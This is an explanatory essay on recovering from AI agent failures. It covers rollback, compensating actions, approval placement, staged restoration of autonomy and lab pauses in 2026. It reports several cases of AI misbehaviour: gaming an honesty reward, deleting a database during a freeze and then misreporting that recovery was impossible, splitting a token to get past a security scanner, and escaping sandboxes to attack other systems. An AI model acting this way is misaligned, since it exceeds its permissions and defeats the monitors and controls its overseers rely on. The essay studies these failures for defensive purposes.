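A fast takeover can also be a poor one. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less warning acted sooner, but generally handled the situation worse and checked their surroundings less. Putting a foot on the brake takes much less time than working out whether the next lane is free. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers more than a kilometre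 in that time.

A clerk who takes over from the payment agent usually has more time than a driver, but also more to work out. The clerk has to know which payments went out, which are half finished and which steps can still be undone. The agent's summary is unreliable if its reports are part of the problem, so the clerk should start from the bank's records. A clerk who has not matched an invoice in years will need even more time.

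### Rollback and compensation

The simplest way to undo an agent's work is to return to a checkpoint, here meaning a saved copy of the system's state. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. It also changed the training tasks, because the model could otherwise have learned the same habits again.

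A rollback discards good changes along with bad ones. If the payment company restored its whole supplier file on 27 March from a copy made on 2 March, it would separate the two Northgates but lose 25 days of legitimate changes. Restoring only the two affected records would avoid this, but the company would need to know which ones they are.

Rollback also works only on state that the operator controls. For longer jobs with outside effects, database researchers developed compensating actions. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) divides a long transaction into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ that may need undoing with a compensating step Cᵢ. If the fourth step fails, the system runs C₃, then C₂, then C₁.

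Compensation doesn't have to restore the exact earlier state. A refund compensates for a charge, but both stay on the customer's statement. Other programs can also act on the intermediate results before the compensation runs. If the agent changes an account number at noon and changes it back at one, a payment another program sent at half past twelve will still have gone to the wrong account.

### Where approval belongs in a five-step task

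Suppose the agent has to pay a $4,000 invoice from a supplier that has changed banks. The task has five steps, and only the fourth cannot be undone.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a draft payment from the invoice | Delete the draft |
| 2 | Update the supplier's account number | Put back the old number |
| 3 | Move $4,000 into the payments account | Move it back |
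| 4 | Send the money | None that is reliable; the recipient may refuse to return it |
| 5 | Mark the invoice as paid | Remove the mark |

Approval belongs between steps 3 and 4. By then the agent has settled the payee, the account number and the amount, so the clerk can judge the complete payment. The company can also still undo everything the agent has done. Before step 1, the agent would not yet have chosen an account number. Asking for approval at every step would mean five prompts per invoice, four of them for easily reversed actions, and people who see many harmless prompts may stop reading them.

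Safin and Balta make a similar distinction in their scale of agency, which ranks agents by the range of things they can affect. An agent at level 4 can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At level 5 it can make payments, final submissions and other changes that are hard to undo. One of their tactics, "write staging", would here mean preparing the payment as a pending record and committing it only after approval.

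The irreversible step should come as late as possible. If each step has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of a failure after payment is 2% when payment is step 4 of 5, and 5.9% when it is step 2. If step 5 fails, the agent should retry it, because the earlier steps no longer need undoing. Retrying step 4 is dangerous unless the bank recognises a repeated payment reference, since a lost confirmation looks much like a failed payment.

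None of this helps when a fault doesn't cause any step to fail. When the agent pays the wrong Northgate, all five steps succeed, so no compensation starts. The approver has to catch that error by checking the original invoice.

### Undo for AI agents

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use such methods when repairing faults in cloud services. The system treats a group of repair actions as a transaction and compares the service's health before and after it. If the service is worse off, the system undoes the actions and tries something else. On two benchmarks, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents. Undoing a bad attempt seems to make repairs more successful as well as safer, because the next attempt doesn't start with the damage left by the last. But the method needs a health measure that reflects the damage. Checking that servers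 are running normally, for example, wouldn't detect a wrongly merged supplier record.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) tested a prototype that intercepts risky commands and takes a snapshot of the files before the agent changes them. It intercepted all the high-risk commands in the tests and restored the files after every failed action. This made each transaction 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, longer. That delay is small for most coding work, but restoring files would not have withdrawn the submission to GitHub.

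A working undo function helps only if someone tries it. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted an investor's database during a freeze on changes that he had declared. When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback would not work. He tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

The agent's claim was too pessimistic, and that kind of error can also do harm. Someone who believed it might have rebuilt the records by hand or overwritten data that was still recoverable. The way to find out whether a backup works is to test restoring from it, preferably before anything goes wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Separating the databases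 addresses the danger directly because it works even if the agent ignores a freeze.

### Returning autonomy in stages

A repaired agent could go straight back to its old job, but then the first test of the repair would be a real payment. The payment company might use these stages instead:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on a copy of the data, with no access to the bank | It keeps apart 50 planted pairs of suppliers with the same name |
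| 2 | Prepare real payments, while a clerk enters each account number from the invoice | Its account numbers match the clerk's on 300 payments |
| 3 | Send payments that a clerk has approved | No faults in 3,000 payments, with planted errors to measure how many the clerk catches |
| 4 | Send routine payments alone, after a three-day hold | None; the clerk goes on checking a sample |

If the agent still merged one pair in 17, it would have about a 5% chance of passing the first test. Provided the reviewer misses nothing, 300 clean payments rule out a 1% fault rate with about 95% confidence, and 3,000 rule out a 0.1% rate with the same confidence. At 10,000 payments a month, the third stage would take about nine days.

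Few of those real payments would involve two suppliers with the same name, so the planted pairs are the main test of this repair. The later stages are for finding problems that the repair may have introduced. If the agent merges two suppliers again at any stage, it should return to the first stage.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In 2026 OpenAI went through much of this sequence with the model that had posted to GitHub. The model had also tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two fragments and had its code rejoin them at run time. Each step could look harmless alone. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

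It then turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and it made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the misses were all low-severity. It then restored limited internal access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

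Replaying old failures is a sensible test because it checks the repair against the behaviour that made it necessary. But OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model doesn't always repeat its earlier choices in a replay. The low-severity misses include the command to kill every process, which did no damage only because it timed out. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to let it continue, so the safeguard may have the same weaknesses as other approval prompts.

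The repair was also local. OpenAI published this account on the day it discovered that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every use of a model with tools. Anthropic found a similar gap. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to that and related work, but it concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

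### Restarting paused work

After the July incidents, both companies paused some training and testing. Much of it was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. They restarted the paused work piece by piece.

| Paused work | Restart | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on models meant for release | After two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
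| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | 28 August | New safety and security standards for its training environment |
| OpenAI's most capable models, paused again in September | 1 October, after 11 days | Attacks by its own agents on the containment; repairs; no internet access |
| Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations | By 31 August | A classifier that blocks escape attempts; a scan of past runs; stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
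| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | By 31 August | Partners' agreement to rules on isolation, scope and monitoring |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks | A similar classifier; manual review for some tasks that were still on hold |

OpenAI's new rule for alarms reverses the usual burden of proof. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The rule would have required them to act about five hours sooner. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it supervises.

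Anthropic tells its testing partners to check each exercise before it starts. The model should first try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and stop if it succeeds. Partners should also confirm that the challenge has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a solution out of bounds. They should tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. The prompts in the July incidents included that claim, which was false.

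The company had used a strict test for return to service once before. In April it began a freeze of about a month on changes to its RL environments, the tasks and scoring programs that a model trains on. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. Each fixed environment also needed a new certification before it could enter a training run. Even so, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

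OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with bait that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the original attack, attacked the bait in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. The result was encouraging, but on 20 September, only 23 days after the large training run resumed, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

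OpenAI paused again and set teams of agents to attack its containment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to company statements in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After repairs, OpenAI said it had found no way online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. This doesn't rule out routes that were hard to use or that its monitoring could detect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier pilot review. One weakness could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they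 had not verified this.

By November OpenAI had a standing three-stage procedure for releasing models, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model first works in sandboxes without live internet access, then does practical work for employees, and then reaches the public. It needs a safety review to advance. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet these standards, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

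Anthropic also slowed down without a new incident to prompt it. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. New frontier models must also wait 14 days before they can help build their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

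### Whether anyone had found the cause

Before restarting, both companies knew how their agents had reached the internet. In Anthropic's case someone had left a connection open, and in OpenAI's September case the cause was a configuration error. On 31 August, when its evaluations and most of its RL were already running again, Anthropic was still investigating the separate question of why the models used these openings.

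Anthropic suspected that training tasks which reward cheating were partly responsible. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments and then tested it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model behaved much better before that training. Such tasks can therefore produce this behaviour, but the experiment does not show that they did so in July.

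In a later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 kept treating the real internet as a simulation. In a replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right about that, so the 30% may overstate the danger.

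There is a reasonable case for restarting anyway. A sealed network stops an agent whatever the cause of its behavior, so containment doesn't depend on diagnosis the way Cruise's pull-over did. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Some causes may also be impossible to study without running the models, which is partly why OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest one was on hold.

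But this argument requires containment to hold, and OpenAI's failed again in September. Monitoring can't fully make up for that. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it treated the environment as simulated. OpenAI expects to need further pauses as new problems arise, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.
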